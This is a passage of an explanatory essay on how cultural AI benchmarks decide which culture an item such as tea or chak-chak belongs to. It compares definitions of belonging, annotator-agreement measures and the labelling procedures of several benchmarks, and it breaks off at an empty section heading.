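# Ground truth for cultural association in AI evaluation: who decides which culture an item belongs to

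## What can it mean to say that an item belongs to a culture?

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how much an AI model knows about the food, clothing, festivals or customs of different societies. In many of these questions, the researcher gives the model an item (a dish, a garment, a name, a photograph of a ceremony) and asks which culture it belongs to. A program then compares the reply with the reference label, which is the answer the benchmark's makers stored beforehand. The model's accuracy is the share of its replies that match their labels.

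For *When Tom Eats Kimchi* (2025), Kim, Thu and colleagues collected photographs of food, clothes and festivals from five countries, 33 per country in each category. They asked three models that accept images questions such as "Which country is the food in the photo the most associated with?" They mainly wanted to know whether accuracy falls when an image editor replaces the person in the picture with someone of another ethnicity, but they marked answers about altered and unaltered pictures the same way. The models answer in their own words, and a reply counts as correct if it contains the label or a variant that the researchers allow, such as "Scotland", "Wales" or "Irish" for the United Kingdom. On the unaltered food photographs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the right country for every Korean picture but only a third of the Azerbaijani ones.

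Other benchmarks limit the answers a model can give. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 4,870 questions based on 587 dishes. Some questions have four options, where blind guessing scores 25%, and others are yes or no, where it scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 96.2% with four options and 72.5% with yes or no, so an accuracy figure means little without the score expected from guessing.

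Both kinds of marking treat the label as correct. A label becomes ground truth when people treat it as correct independently of the model under test, and sometimes they should not. Zeng and colleagues audited their own data and removed 25 items labelled with the wrong culture. One was "Mexican bread", a category in Chinese bakeries, which had been listed under Mexican cuisine. That mistake is easy to recognise, but the same paper contains a harder case. Five people with different culinary backgrounds answered 350 of the questions, and their majority answer differed from the stored one on 46. Zeng and colleagues take the annotators' high agreement with one another (0.946) as a sign that the labels are reliable. But the annotators agreed with each other more than with the labels, and this does not show which side was wrong on the 46. Some of those questions ask about ingredients or cooking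 steps rather than culture. For those that do concern culture, deciding who was wrong requires knowing what the label was supposed to record.

### Five relations under one phrase

Benchmarks use different definitions of belonging, and some use more than one. *CulturalMenuBench* labels a dish from outside China by its "country of origin", but selected dishes that were "widely recognized as representative" of their cuisine. Kim and colleagues asked which country a food is most associated with, then marked the replies against the item's "culture of origin". *TALES* (2025), a study of how models represent cultures in stories, has one sample question that treats sushi as a "traditional dish" of a country and another that treats jadoh as a traditional dish of a community in Northeast India. Annotators for *Camellia* (2025), a benchmark for Asian languages, could decide whether a food was Indian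 by checking that it fitted the gap in "I tried some Indian … yesterday, it was delicious". For *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024), annotators had to write answers that most people in their own cultural group would accept.

At least five relations hide in this variety.

| Relation | A question that names it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical origin | Where did people first make or use the item? | Physical remains, documents, genetics |
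| Emblem | Which culture does the item stand for in people's minds? | The answers of a stated group of people |
| Common use today | Where do people use it most? | Consumption figures, once "most" has a unit |
| Official or legal claim | Which state or body has listed, registered or protected it? | The list or register |
| A community's own claim | Which community calls the item its own? | What members of that community say |

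For some items all five lead to the same place, and then nobody notices that there are five. Tea is not such an item.

### Tea

The best physical evidence for the origin of tea as a drink comes from China. In *The analysis and identification of charred suspected tea remains*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2021) examined burnt residue from a bowl in a tomb about 2,400 years old in Shandong province. They found caffeine and mineral crystals of the kinds that tea leaves contain, and the residue resembled modern leaves after brewing. They concluded that someone had boiled or brewed tea. The oldest tea remains known before that, from an emperor's mausoleum in Xi'an, were nearly 300 years younger.

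The plant has a different history from the drink. *Domestication Origin and Breeding History of the Tea Plant* (Meegahakumbura, Wambulwa and colleagues, 2018) compared the DNA of 402 plants from China and India and found three lineages that people had domesticated independently, two in China and one in India. According to the United Nations, the plant first grew wild somewhere in a region that covers northeast India, north Myanmar and southwest China, but the exact place is unknown. So the answer to "Where does tea originate?" is China if the question is about the earliest known brewing, China and India if it is about domestication, and possibly Myanmar if it is about the wild plant.

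Tea is an emblem of several countries. Jiang and colleagues call tea drinking one of China's most representative traditions. The Tea & Coffee Trade Journal calls tea India's "national cup", although by its account the British introduced it there for their own market. This need not contradict the genetic evidence, since people can grow a plant in a region for centuries without a national habit of drinking it. Britain is also well known for its attachment to tea. Türkiye was a coffee-drinking country until the First World War cut off its coffee supply, the same journal reports, and the government then started tea growing on the Black Sea coast. An emblem can evidently be recent and come from abroad. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the tomb, because it consists of remarks by archaeologists and a trade magazine, neither of which surveyed Chinese or Indian people about what stands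 for their country.

Consumption figures are available, but for tea, which country comes first depends on whether consumption is measured in total or per head. According to *Current Global Market Situation and Medium-Term Outlook* (2024), a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), China consumed 3 million tonnes of tea in 2022, which was 46% of the world total. India consumed 1.16 million tonnes and Türkiye 250,021. Per head, Türkiye comes first with 3.16 kg a year and Ireland second with 2.19 kg, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Dividing FAO's Turkish total by a population of about 85 million gives 2.9 kg, which is close to the newspaper's figure. The rankings below first place are less certain, as the Tea & Coffee Trade Journal also puts Türkiye first but has Ireland at 1.52 kg, behind China and Morocco.

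According to FAO's *International Tea Day* page, the organisation has officially designated six tea-growing sites as agricultural heritage of global importance. Four are in China, one is in Japan and one is in South Korea. India and Türkiye, the second and third largest consumers of tea, have none. The designation recognises a way of farming a particular landscape and doesn't assign the drink to any culture, so a benchmark maker who used it to label "tea" would be applying it beyond its purpose.

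An item can also belong to a culture in the sense that a community claims it as its own. *Tea and tea drinking: China's outstanding contributions to the mankind* makes such a claim in its title, and relates as history that Shen Nong discovered tea in 2737 BC, when the leaves relieved his poisoning from tasting wild herbs. Jiang and colleagues treat the same story as legend. Who is right doesn't matter here, because this kind of belonging depends only on people making the claim. The article shows that some people do, though it is thin evidence of how many. The claim also doesn't exclude claims by other communities. FAO describes tea as a symbol of hospitality and tradition in many communities around the world, and any of them could claim its own way of drinking tea.

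Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Which country is tea most associated with?", with the options China, India, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The answer is China if the criterion is the earliest known brewing, China or India if it is domestication, and Türkiye if it is consumption per head. If the criterion is tea's role as a national symbol, all four answers are defensible, and the United Kingdom is defensible on hardly any other basis. China may seem like the obvious answer because it meets several of these criteria, but each criterion gives a different set of countries.

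### What is there to be right about?

The relations also differ in what makes an answer true. Origin is a question of fact, in the sense that a find can overturn a label everybody had accepted. The residue that Jiang and colleagues tested either contained caffeine or did not, whatever anyone in China, India or Britain believed about tea.

Archaeology can only partly settle where an item comes from, because somebody has to decide what the item is and what counts as its beginning. The wild tea plant, the crop, the brewed drink, and tea with milk and spices all have different origins. Somebody also has to translate the answer into the benchmark's units, and most benchmarks use countries to stand in for cultures. The bowl came from the capital of the Zhu Kingdom, one of many states that existed before there was a unified China, but the label "China" attaches it to a modern country.

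Whether an item is a culture's emblem depends on what people think. If Indians stopped regarding tea as their national drink, it would stop being one, and no discovery in a tomb could show that they were mistaken. A survey could establish that seven in ten adults in Delhi name tea, but that would be a fact about adults in Delhi. Whoever turns it into the label "India" has chosen whose judgement counts, and a different choice could give a different label. Whether a community claims an item as its own also depends on what people think, but in that case the community's judgement counts by definition.

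Benchmark makers tend to settle such matters by majority vote. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 culture benchmarks from an anthropological standpoint and found several, mostly on morals and social norms, that use the annotators' majority vote as ground truth. They object that this treats disagreement as noise, and they want benchmarks to record more than one ground truth where people dispute the answer. Recording several answers seems right for emblems and claims, but less obviously right for the bowl in Shandong, where the majority could be wrong. Benchmark makers can't tell which case applies until they specify which relation the label records.

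This is why a question that doesn't name the relation has no determinate answer. "Does tea belong to India?" can't be answered without knowing which relation is meant, just as "Is Ankara far?" can't be answered without knowing from where, and more research on tea won't help. A model that answers "Türkiye" based on correct consumption figures is marked wrong if the label records origin. Its accuracy then reflects both its information about tea and how well it interpreted what the makers meant, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. If one annotator had origin in mind and another had emblems, no single interpretation fits all the labels.

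People manage with "belongs to" every day, mostly because they talk about items on which the relations coincide. Kimchi comes from Korea, people eat it there, and it is a Korean emblem, so leaving the relation unnamed causes no confusion. Kim and colleagues chose their pictures to keep cultural overlap low, and left out American pizza because people everywhere eat pizza. That is a sensible way to get clean labels, but a high score on such items doesn't show how the model would do with tea, or with any dish that several countries share.

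A question can name the relation in a few words. *Macaron* (2026), a benchmark in which people fill in question templates with details from their own culture, includes a template for asking which of several foods is "not originally from" a given city or country. An annotator could still wonder whether to go by the plant or the drink, but the question is now about origin rather than emblems or consumption.

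### Measuring agreement

When a label rests on judgement, its makers usually report how far their annotators agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people gave the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who answered at random would also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

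Suppose two annotators judge two batches of 100 dishes, answering yes or no to "Is this dish an emblem of India?" About half the dishes in one batch are good candidates, as are nearly all of those in the other.

| | Mixed batch | Nearly all "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both answer no | 45 | 0 |
| First yes, second no | 5 | 5 |
| First no, second yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement pₒ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
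| Each annotator's share of "yes" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Chance agreement pₑ | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the mixed batch, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for a shared yes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for a shared no, or 0.50. The annotators agreed on 0.90 of the dishes, which is 0.40 of the possible 0.50 above chance, so kappa is 0.80. In the second batch, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Two people who each said yes to 95 dishes at random would agree slightly more often than these annotators did, so kappa is slightly below zero. The first kappa looks excellent and the second looks like noise, even though both pairs agreed on 90 dishes out of 100.

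Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, ran into this with a benchmark of cultural sensitivities and harmful requests in ten countries. Two native speakers per country checked, among other things, whether each item fitted its category, and both said yes to more than 90% of the items. Kappa fell towards zero, so the researchers reported the percentage instead, between 92.7% and 98.1% depending on the criterion. They call the low kappa a well-known artefact, which is right in that it doesn't mean the annotators were guessing. But the high percentage doesn't show that the annotators could recognise a bad item, since they saw so few. The annotators also rated how offensive a breach of each custom would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement on these ratings was 0.50, which is moderate by convention, using a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones.

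Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so no value of it shows that a label is correct. Two annotators who both take "belongs to" to mean origin will agree about tea. Two who both judge by consumption per head will also agree, but they may choose a different culture from the first pair. A low kappa may only mean that the annotators interpreted "belongs to" differently.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic as kappa but works with any number of annotators, missing labels, and rankings or numbers as well as categories. It is therefore the usual choice when many annotators each label only some of the items.

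The F1 score is useful when an item may have several correct cultures, because it compares a set of answers with a set of labels. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave). For example, if the labels for tea were China, India, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, and a model answered China, India and Japan, precision would be 2/3, recall 1/2 and F1 about 0.57.

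An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' replies when matching words would be too crude. Kim and colleagues used one for the names of dishes, giving it the label and the reply and asking for a yes or no. Judges make mistakes, so researchers compare them with people. On 350 replies from seven countries, Choi and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators 87.6% of the time (kappa 0.75) about whether a model had detected a cultural problem. A judge that relies on a reference label, as Kim and colleagues' does, also reproduces any errors in that label.

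## Who supplies the correct answers in today's benchmarks?

The final decision on a reference label may rest with a panel of five people from an online recruitment platform, the volunteers who edit a public database, or a series of filters that sorts web pages. These arrangements differ most in how they handle conflicting answers, which determines whose answers are kept.

### Authors and verifiers

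*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 English questions about life in 45 countries and regions. The question writers did not have the final say on the answers. Each writer started from something familiar, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. A language model turned this into a question with four options, and the writer edited it and tried to make it harder for a model to answer. The researchers then removed questions unrelated to any of the regions, which left more than 3,000 at that stage.

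Five independent verifiers from the country answered each remaining question. They could tick several options, or say that no option was correct or that they didn't know. An option counted as correct if at least four of the five ticked it. The researchers dropped every question where no option reached four votes, at least 1,300 in all. The verifiers therefore had the final say on which of the author's options were correct, but they couldn't add an answer that the author had left out. This procedure gives fairly dependable labels, but it leaves out almost everything that compatriots disagree about.

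The benchmark has 142 questions with several right answers. Chiu and colleagues give the example of which utensils Chinese people usually use. Chopsticks are the most likely answer, but people also use spoons, depending on the dish. Verifiers can select both, so both can count as correct.

The easy version of the benchmark turns them into multiple choice by combining the answers. A similar question about India lists chopsticks, fork and knife, hands, and "a spoon only", and the model must choose the right combination. All four combinations include the spoon, so the question doesn't test what a model knows about spoon use in India. A model only needs to know that Indians commonly eat with their hands and not with chopsticks.

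In the hard version, a model judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four answers are right, so random guessing succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. If chopsticks and spoons are both correct for the Chinese question, a model that accepts chopsticks but rejects spoons gets no credit. The four-vote threshold can also penalize a model that knows more. Suppose all five verifiers tick chopsticks and three also tick spoons. Spoons miss the threshold, so the stored answer for spoons is "false", and a model that answers "true" gets no credit for the question even though most verifiers agreed with it.

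On the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on questions with several, while people did only 6.1 percentage points worse on the second kind. OpenAI's o1 did best, with about 61% overall. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. Chiu and colleagues attribute the gap to models' tendency to settle on a single answer. That is plausible, but questions with several answers are also the ones where a label is most likely to depend on whether a fourth verifier marked an answer as correct.

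In the same paper, Chiu and colleagues also tested a simple program that ignored the questions and chose the option whose wording was closest in meaning to the name of the country, as measured by another model. It scored 40.4% on the easy version, where blind guessing scores 25%. They take this as a warning that models can guess. The result also suggests that many of the correct answers are things people already associate with the country, more like emblems than records of daily life.

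### Counting what people say

In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) let people answer in their own words. Their benchmark covers 16 countries and regions with 500 question templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each place answered every question, each giving up to three short answers. If someone didn't know, the researchers discarded the reply and asked another person. They stopped when they had five valid replies or more than five people had said they didn't know.

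One or two reviewers per country then merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and deleted answers that seemed to come from a misunderstanding. Reviewers can delete a respondent's answer without a vote. The other answers stay in the data with their vote counts.

Whether a minority answer counts as correct then depends on the format of the test. Suppose three of the five Greek respondents name bread rings as the preschool snack and one names yoghurt. In the short-answer format, a model can give either answer and be right, because any answer on the list counts. In the multiple-choice format, only the answer with the most votes is correct, so yoghurt can't be.

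On average, the leading answer got 3.16 votes out of five, below the four that CulturalBench requires. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is easier for five people to recognise the same answer on a list than to think of it independently.

Chiu and colleagues object that nobody checked BLEnD's finished questions. The objection has some force for the multiple-choice format, where the wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. An answer from Mexico may also be true of Spain, even if none of the five Spaniards asked gave it. Myung and colleagues themselves found that Spain and Mexico were among the pairs of countries whose answers overlapped most, as were the United States and the United Kingdom.

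### Looking the answer up

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, instead of annotators to assign items to cultures. It asks a model in 13 languages for a short text about, say, a person from China having dinner. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, picks out the foods, and a program looks up each one's country of origin in Wikidata.

A word can match several entries in the database. "Lemon", for example, is the name of both a fruit and a film. The program follows each matching entry's links upwards ("instance of", "subclass of", "part of") and keeps the entry if any path leads to a suitable category, such as food. If no entry has such a path, the item remains unresolved. For books and music, the program can also retrieve the nationality of the author or performer.

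One of the scores, culture specificity, is the share of all items in a model's texts that are linked to the country in the prompt. In one example, a model writing in German about Americans reading their favourite books mentions *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. It scores two out of three because *The Hobbit* is British. Many Americans love *The Hobbit*, so the score measures where books come from rather than what Americans read. Unlike most benchmarks, this one names the relation between item and country.

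In this evaluation, no one can overrule Wikidata. A Thai cook who thinks an entry is wrong can edit the database, as anyone can, but can't change the evaluation's answers directly. Items missing from Wikidata can't be assigned a country, which affects some cultures more than others. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) extracted cultural items for 29 countries from Wikidata and report gaps for many non-Western countries. They also found that the data was fullest in English, whatever the country.

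Wikidata, rather than the models, may account for some of one of Zhao and colleagues' main findings, that models tend to show stronger cultural awareness in English. Their program searches Wikidata for an item's name in the language of the prompt and falls back on English if it finds nothing. If a model names a regional dish in Thai and Wikidata has no Thai or English entry under that name, the dish can't add to the model's score.

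Wikipedia has a related problem, because each language edition is a separate encyclopedia with its own editors. *Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia* (Laufer, Flöck and colleagues, 2014) compared articles about 31 European cuisines in 27 language editions. It measured the overlap between two articles by dividing the number of pages that both link to by the number that at least one links to. If one edition linked French cuisine to wine, cheese and baguettes, and another linked it to cheese, lamb and foie gras, the overlap would be one in five, or 0.2.

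The editions describe the same cuisines in widely different ways. In 2014, an article about a cuisine had on average 223 editors in the English edition and about 12 in the Croatian one, so a handful of people can shape how a small edition describes a whole food culture. These differences needn't mean that an edition is wrong. Laufer and colleagues cite earlier research which found that editions rarely contradict each other and mostly emphasise different facts. Two benchmark makers who took "typical French foods" from different editions would get different lists, even though every item on both could be French.

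### Mining the web

*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) describes CANDLE, a system that produced 1.1 million statements from ordinary web pages, such as "Tofu is a major ingredient in many East Asian cuisines." The result is a knowledge base, not a test, but some tests use its contents. According to Chiu and colleagues, *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* draws on it.

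CANDLE works by throwing things away. For food in 196 countries, it started with 8 billion English sentences.

1. The system looked for sentences that mention a country, and kept 300 million.
2. Hand-written rules removed anything that wasn't a general statement. "Germans like their currywurst" passes, but "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" doesn't. This left 13 million.
3. A language model estimated whether each sentence was about food, which left 769,000.
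4. The system grouped sentences with similar meanings into 42,000 clusters, and GPT-3 wrote a summary of each.
5. It extracted the key terms that most sentences in a cluster share.
6. It ranked the clusters and applied a last set of filters, which left 8,800.

The sixth step ranks statements by the average of four scores, including how often a statement occurs and how far it sets the country apart. Customs that many countries share tend to rank lower. If the web pages about twenty countries all mention offering tea to guests, for example, that statement gets a low distinctiveness score for each of them. The last filters include about 200 text patterns that one engineer wrote in a day. They remove restaurant advertisements and animal breeds such as the German Shepherd.

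None of this requires anybody from the country concerned. Crowd workers later rated samples of the output on a scale from 0 to 2. Plausibility averaged 1.50 for statements about five large countries and 1.25 for a sample from all 196. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most workers on the platform are from the United States and India, and the instructions encouraged them to search the web if they didn't know a statement. So for many countries, an outsider was checking one web page against others. The ratings had no effect on the contents. A statement that all three raters thought false would have stayed in, and true statements that matched a bad pattern had already been removed.

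Later knowledge bases have changed the source of their material more than the principle. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) mentions successors that draw from Wikipedia, from TikTok and Reddit, or from language models.

### Mixed collection

SCALE, the repository that Stepanyan and colleagues built, lists named items for 29 countries, such as lavash under Armenian cuisine, and draws them from three sources. The first items came from Wikidata. Then the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the existing list for a country and topic and asked ten times for 30 more items. Finally, people in nine countries contributed foods, clothes and festivals they knew from their own communities, which added about 200 new items per topic.

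The researchers ranked the model's suggestions by popularity in web searches and had three annotators from the country check only the least popular 30%, on the theory that obscure items are more likely to be invented. They acknowledge that the other 70% may contain errors. This method is a reasonable way to catch dishes that don't exist, but a poor way to catch real dishes assigned to the wrong country. If the model had listed sushi as Korean, for example, the annotators would not have checked it, because sushi is popular.

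The three annotators were asked, "In the culture of your country, is [Item] a part of [Category]?", and one yes was enough to keep an item. The instructions give pizza in Italy as an example of a yes and the Eiffel Tower in Italy as an example of a no, but these examples don't settle less clear cases. An annotator in Brazil who eats pizza every week could answer yes or no for pizza, depending on whether "part of" means origin or common use.

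Missing items also matter because Stepanyan and colleagues use the repository to measure models. They asked models about dishes, festivals and other topics without naming a country, then counted how many answers included items from each country. American items appeared in 63% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and Iranian items in 3%. If the Iranian list is less complete than the American one, the count will have missed some Iranian items. Missing items alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the exact figures depend on the lists.

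*JuICE* (2026), which studies mistakes in longer texts, also mixes people with models, but gives people a veto. Models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for four countries. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Two native speakers and two language models marked passages that seemed wrong. A passage marked by one person counted as an error only if the other agreed, and one marked by a model counted only if both people agreed.

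A model can therefore propose a label in JuICE but can't establish one. The results support this arrangement. When the researchers used 2026 models as judges, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51, and no model found more than 48% of the errors people spotted. But the veto can also lower a judge's score, because marking a passage that only one of the two native speakers thought was wrong counts as a false alarm.

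The effect of these voting rules is easy to underestimate. If researchers choose verifiers at random, the chance that a label is kept depends on the share of the population that would say yes to the item (or, for JuICE, would call the passage wrong), as follows.

| Share of people who would say yes | One yes out of three (SCALE) | Four out of five (CulturalBench) | Two out of two (JuICE) |
|---|---|---|---|
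| 10% | 27% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 40% | 78% | 9% | 16% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 92% | 81% |

An item that 40% of the population would accept usually gets into SCALE but rarely into CulturalBench. Stepanyan and colleagues chose to accept an item on a single yes because a dish may be familiar in only one region or religious community, and a no from elsewhere doesn't make it foreign. This reasoning holds if the yes comes from someone who knows the region, but the rule also keeps mistakes when the yes comes from someone who misread the question, and the vote count is the same in both cases.

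### Who counts as an insider

These calculations assume that the verifiers are a random sample of the population, which they never are. Every project has a rule about who may speak for a culture.

CulturalBench required verifiers to have the country's nationality and to have lived mainly there before they were 18. BLEnD required native speakers from the region who had spent over half their lives there. JuICE required native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country and were proficient in English. SCALE's annotators were native to the country, fluent in its main language, and living there when recruited.

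For Voir Dire, a benchmark of American and Chinese judgements about images, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (*Jury Duty*, 2026) chose people who identified with the culture and its ethnic group, spoke the language fluently, and spent at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. Where they lived was not a criterion. All were between 24 and 30, so that generational differences wouldn't affect the results. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of image generators, has a looser rule. In its second round of annotation, images with Chinese or Hindi prompts or cues went to unpaid volunteers who were "familiar with that language and culture".

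To see how much the rules differ, imagine that each project is recruiting for a benchmark about China and that four people apply:

- Lin, 28, is an American citizen who was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, speaks fluent Mandarin, identifies as Chinese and spends two hours a day on Chinese social media.
- Wei, 27, is a Chinese citizen who left Chengdu for London at 19, speaks good English and no longer uses Chinese apps.
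- Mrs Zhao, 65, has farmed in Sichuan all her life and speaks no English.
- Tan, 41, is a Malaysian citizen and native speaker of Mandarin who moved from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou at 20 and speaks good English.

| | CulturalBench | BLEnD | JuICE | SCALE | Voir Dire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Wei | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mrs Zhao | on paper | yes | no | yes | no |
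| Tan | no | no | yes | no | no |

Mrs Zhao meets CulturalBench's formal requirements but would not take part in practice, because its questions are in English and its verifiers come from an online platform. She and Lin might well give different answers about what people in China eat for breakfast, and no project would collect both. A rule requiring birth in China and current residence in the United States would produce another different panel, made up only of emigrants.

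A bilingual 26-year-old student in Shanghai who is often online satisfies all five rules. Researchers also recruit annotators in places that favour this kind of person. JuICE and Voir Dire both recruited through universities. Among CulturalBench's South Asian annotators, 92% were under 40 and none were 60 or older. Myung and colleagues, who built BLEnD, say that their respondents for a country sometimes came from a single locality, and that most of the language experts who helped them were academics with good English. For North Korea, they couldn't find enough people who met their own rule, and a South Korean researcher helped inspect the data.

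Lee and colleagues think their choice of annotators probably affected their results. All ten were familiar with both cultures, and the researchers expect that people who knew only one would have disagreed more.

The instructions given to annotators can also determine part of the answer. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, asked people whether various foods were "cultural food items" of a given culture. They defined these as foods that either originate in the culture or are emblematic of some group within it, so one label covers two different relations. In their sample answers for Malaysia, ayam goreng, a type of fried chicken, counts as a cultural food item, but "fried chicken" and rice do not because people eat them in many other countries. Under these instructions, a Malaysian who considers rice central to the national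 diet would have to answer no.

CulturalBench offers direct evidence that the choice of insiders matters. Some questions about Welsh customs failed the vote because verifiers from elsewhere in the United Kingdom said they didn't know the answer. The researchers then gave the questions to people living in Wales. They did the same for specific groups in the United States, but the recruitment platform didn't let them select people this narrowly in most other countries. For example, a question about a custom of one Indian state needed four out of five votes from Indians in general.

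## What is the correct answer when several countries share a dish?

People make the sweet chak-chak in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and among the Tatars and Bashkirs in Russia. Even if five verifiers from any one of these countries all agreed that the dish was theirs, a benchmark that stores one country per dish would have to reject the other four countries. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues, 2025) introduces BORSCH, a dataset that can store all five. It contains 1,147 dishes with Russian names and 823 with Ukrainian names.

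Shared dishes are common in this region, partly because of Soviet policy. According to the Armenian Institute, a cultural organisation in London, Soviet cuisine combined Uzbek plov, Georgian kharcho and Ukrainian borscht with dishes from imperial Russia and central Europe. An official cookbook from 1939 promoted this diet across the Soviet Union.

### How BORSCH got its labels

The researchers began with Wikidata, but fewer than a fifth of the dishes they found there came from post-Soviet countries. So they searched a large collection of web text for phrases that often come before dish names, such as "how to cook", and had annotators pick out the dishes from the words that followed. They then repeated the search using the new names.

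Two annotators, one fluent in Russian and the other in Ukrainian, searched the web to find where each dish came from. They could list several countries, and did so for 20% of the Russian dishes and 27% of the Ukrainian ones. They had to find more than one source for each decision and flag any dish for which they couldn't, so that the researchers could leave it out.

The annotators recorded origins as two-letter country codes. The Tatars and Bashkirs have no such code, so their part in chak-chak appears as "Russia". The article explains this, but the published files give each dish's origin only as a country. A model that answered "the Tatars" would be more precise than the label, but the marking program searches for country names and would find none.

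The label for chak-chak also mixes two kinds of belonging, origin and common use. Lavrouk and colleagues write that the dish originates from Central Asia, but they justify listing the five countries by saying that it is "a common delicacy in all of those nations". If the label recorded only origin, Russia's place on it would need a separate argument, since the Tatars and Bashkirs live mostly around the Volga and the Urals rather than in Central Asia.

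The rule requiring several sources is sensible, but it favours dishes that people have written about online. *Macaron* has a similar rule, under which question writers can check their answers with any search engine and should avoid ambiguous questions. Both rules make the remaining labels more reliable by removing some of the dishes whose origin is hardest to settle.

### What a kappa of 0.879 establishes

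To compare the two languages fairly, the researchers made a parallel set of 433 dishes from post-Soviet countries, each with a Russian and a Ukrainian name. A second annotator checked the dishes' origins, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa = 0.879). This indicates that someone else who follows the same procedure will usually reach the same answer, so careless mistakes are probably rare.

Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence that their answers are true when both may have read the same sources. Suppose that 10% of web articles about dishes give the wrong origin. If both annotators read the same article about each dish, they always agree, and both are wrong about 10% of the dishes. If they read different articles with unrelated errors, both are wrong about only 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and one is wrong while the other is right about 18%. Sharing a source therefore raises their kappa but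 also gives them ten times as many undetected errors.

Lavrouk and colleagues don't report which sources the annotators used or which dishes they disagreed about. If the disagreements were mostly about dishes that both Russia and Ukraine claim, the labels would be least reliable where they matter most. Borscht is an obvious candidate, because UNESCO put its Ukrainian tradition on a heritage list in 2022.

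The figure is also hard to interpret because Cohen's kappa compares single answers, while these labels can contain several countries. Suppose one annotator lists all five countries for chak-chak and the other leaves out Tajikistan. They disagree if the whole list counts as one answer, but they agree on 14 of 15 answers if each post-Soviet country counts as a separate yes or no. The article doesn't specify which method produced the 0.879.

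The check covered only the parallel set, which includes 300 of the Russian dishes and 307 of the Ukrainian ones. The labels for the other 847 Russian and 516 Ukrainian dishes depend on one person's research.

### Marking an answer that is partly right

When a label has several countries, an answer can be partly right. BORSCH handles this with the Jaccard score, the same measure of overlap that Laufer and colleagues used for Wikipedia articles. Here it is the number of countries that the answer and the label share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

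J(P, T) = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

P is the set of countries the model named, and T is the set in the label. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The table shows how several answers about chak-chak would score under the actual label and under a label listing only Russia.

| Model's answer | Label: all five countries | Label: Russia only |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
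| Kazakhstan | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| All five countries | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Russia, Ukraine | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The answer "Russia" scores 0.20 under the five-country label and 1.00 under the single-country label, although the model has the same information about chak-chak in both cases. The scores are reversed for an answer that names all five countries. A benchmark with single-country labels therefore rewards models for naming one country and penalises them for also naming the others.

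Whether 0.20 is a fair score for "Russia" depends on how much credit a partial answer should get. The answer includes no wrong countries but leaves out four correct ones. Lavrouk and colleagues also calculated two other measures when they checked whether models that know a dish's origin can describe its appearance. The Dice coefficient, which for sets is the same as the F1 score, gives "Russia" 0.33. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared countries by the size of the smaller set, gives it 1.00. Precision and recall are more informative than any of the three because they separate missing countries from wrong ones. "Russia" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.20.

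Lavrouk and colleagues also marked every answer against the same labels of origin, even though some of their questions were about use. They worded the question five ways in each language. In Russian, three wordings are about origin, while the other two ask where it is customary to serve the dish and where it is popular or traditional. In Ukrainian, only two are about origin, and the other three ask where the dish is traditional or popular, where people cook it and where they eat it. A truthful answer to the Ukrainian question about where people eat borscht could include Canada, but it would lose marks unless Canada were on the label. Since the Ukrainian questions are more often about use, the wording may explain part of any difference between the two languages.

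### One dish, two languages

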